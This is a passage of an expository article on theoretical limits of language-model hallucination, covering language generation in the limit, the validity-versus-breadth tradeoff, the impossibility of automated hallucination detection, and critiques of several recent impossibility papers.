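| 3 | −2 | L₁ | L₁ |
| 4 | 1 | L₁, L₄ | L₄ |
| 5 | 7 | L₁, L₄, L₅ | L₄ |

L₅ is not critical at step 5, because it contains −3 and so doesn't lie inside L₄. The same is true of every later candidate. The algorithm may therefore produce a false statement at step 1 or step 3, but never from step 4 onwards.

The general proof follows the same pattern. Every candidate listed before the true language either contains all of it or lacks at least one of its strings. The adversary must eventually show that missing string, which rules the candidate out. There are finitely many earlier candidates, so after some step all the earlier candidates that remain contain the true language, and the true language becomes critical. Any critical language later in the list must lie inside it, so the last critical language contains only valid strings.

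The proof doesn't establish how many examples the algorithm needs, and the algorithm can't determine when it has received enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, for a finite list, a number of examples fixed in advance is enough. They also extend their main result to a setting where the adversary supplies prompts for the algorithm to complete.

The result is compatible with the diagonal argument because it requires the truth to come from a list that the algorithm knows, whereas Xu and colleagues choose a truth that contradicts the model. The theorem shows that learning only from true statements, without feedback, doesn't by itself force a model to keep producing false ones. It doesn't give developers a way to build a model that never hallucinates, because they have no list of possible worlds.

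### The cost in breadth

The algorithm avoids errors by staying within what the examples support. Suppose the truth is L₁, all whole numbers, and the lowest example so far is −100. Once the algorithm has examined the candidate "−100 and up", it generates only from that language until a lower example appears. Everything it produces is true, but it leaves out infinitely many true statements. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this with mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow part of what it should.

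They left open whether an algorithm must give up breadth in this way, but in this example it must. Suppose an algorithm's range of possible outputs must eventually match the truth exactly. An adversary can start with 0, 1, 2 and so on, as if the truth were "0 and up". The range must eventually become "0 and up", because that could be the truth. When it does, the adversary shows −1 and continues upwards as if the truth were "−1 and up", until the range changes to match, and then does the same with −2.

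If the algorithm's range never matches the candidate at some stage, the adversary can continue that stage forever, and the algorithm fails for that candidate. If the range eventually matches at every stage, the adversary eventually shows every whole number, so the true language is L₁. The range was then too narrow infinitely many times, so it never settled on L₁. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use the same adversary to show that identification is impossible.

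Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas prove in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) that validity and breadth conflict much more generally. According to *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024), their result settles the question for a large family of language models. Calibrated models face a similar conflict because they must assign unseen facts their share of the probability.

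Breadth in this sense is demanding because it requires the model to be able to produce every true statement. A model that answers questions about medicine can leave out most truths without much loss. The theorem shows that a model must give up some validity or some breadth, but it doesn't show how much of either a useful model needs.

### Detecting hallucinations automatically

A developer who can't prevent every hallucination might still hope to detect them. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, adapt the same game to this problem. The detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the language model can produce a given statement. After each example, it must output a verdict on whether the model can produce anything false. It succeeds if every verdict is correct from some step on.

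Karbasi and colleagues prove that hallucinations can be detected for a list of candidate languages exactly when the true language can be identified from that list. A detector that can identify the true language can check the model's possible outputs one by one and report a hallucination when it finds one outside that language.

The list of number languages shows why detection can fail when identification does. Suppose the model can produce every whole number. It hallucinates if the truth is "0 and up" or "−1 and up", but not if the truth is L₁, which contains every whole number. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the detector reports a hallucination. It then shows −1 and continues upwards until the next report, does the same with −2, and so on. If the reports ever stop, the adversary keeps counting upwards, so the current candidate is the truth and the detector misses a real hallucination.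 Otherwise the adversary eventually shows every whole number, so the truth is L₁ and the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a different list, in which language i contains the multiples of i, and state that no detector exists for it. This is a mistake, because the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually equals i, which identifies the language. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, but this list shows that detection from true examples is possible for some infinite lists.

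Detection becomes possible for every list if the detector is also given labelled errors. In this version of the game, the adversary eventually shows every possible statement, labelled true or false. The detector can then succeed by classifying the model as clean until a statement labelled false is one that the model can produce. If the model hallucinates, such a statement eventually appears. If the model doesn't hallucinate, the detector never raises an alarm. However, the detector can never confirm that a model is clean, because the next labelled error might be one that the model can produce.

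Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training with human feedback, in which people mark bad answers. The theorem shows that labelled errors can supply information that true examples lack, but it concerns a detector that has unlimited labels and determines whether a model could ever output anything false. Practical detectors have few labels, assess one answer at a time, and can be useful without being perfect. The consistency check on SimpleQA, for example, caught many wrong answers without any labelled errors.

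### Two broader claims

In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) describes a model's answer as the outcome of an auction in which components of the model, each with partial knowledge, compete to influence the answer. Ideally, the components would report their knowledge truthfully, the answer would be no more confident than that knowledge supports, every relevant component would contribute, and the answer would be the best their knowledge allows. Karpowicz proves that no way of combining the components can meet all four conditions when they compete over a fact they all hold.

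Karpowicz gives "hallucination" an unusual meaning in this theorem, defining it as excess confidence measured by a stated rule for crediting the components, and says the theorem doesn't prove any answer false. In the version for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, the excess is positive however one divides the network's output into separate contributions, but its size depends on the division. A model that correctly names Paris as the capital of France would show the same kind of excess, so the theorem doesn't limit how often a model can be right.

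In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) claim both that hallucination is inevitable and that a model can avoid it completely by retrieving information from an outside source. The proofs are in an earlier preprint by the same authors, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025). Both claims depend heavily on how the proofs define the truth.

Shi and colleagues use a diagonal argument to claim that hallucination is inevitable. They choose a question and make every answer correct except the one the model considers most likely. The model then answers wrongly with probability at least one divided by the number of possible answers. This counts as hallucination because they set the tolerated error rate below that minimum. With a million possible answers, the tolerance would have to be below one in a million. If answers can be any length, there are infinitely many, and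 no tolerance above zero is low enough for the proof to work.

In the proof that a model can avoid hallucination, the model consults an oracle, an outside source whose answer to every question is correct by definition. A model that copies the oracle is therefore always right. A real search system can miss the relevant document or return a false one, so the proof doesn't show that retrieval eliminates hallucination in practice.
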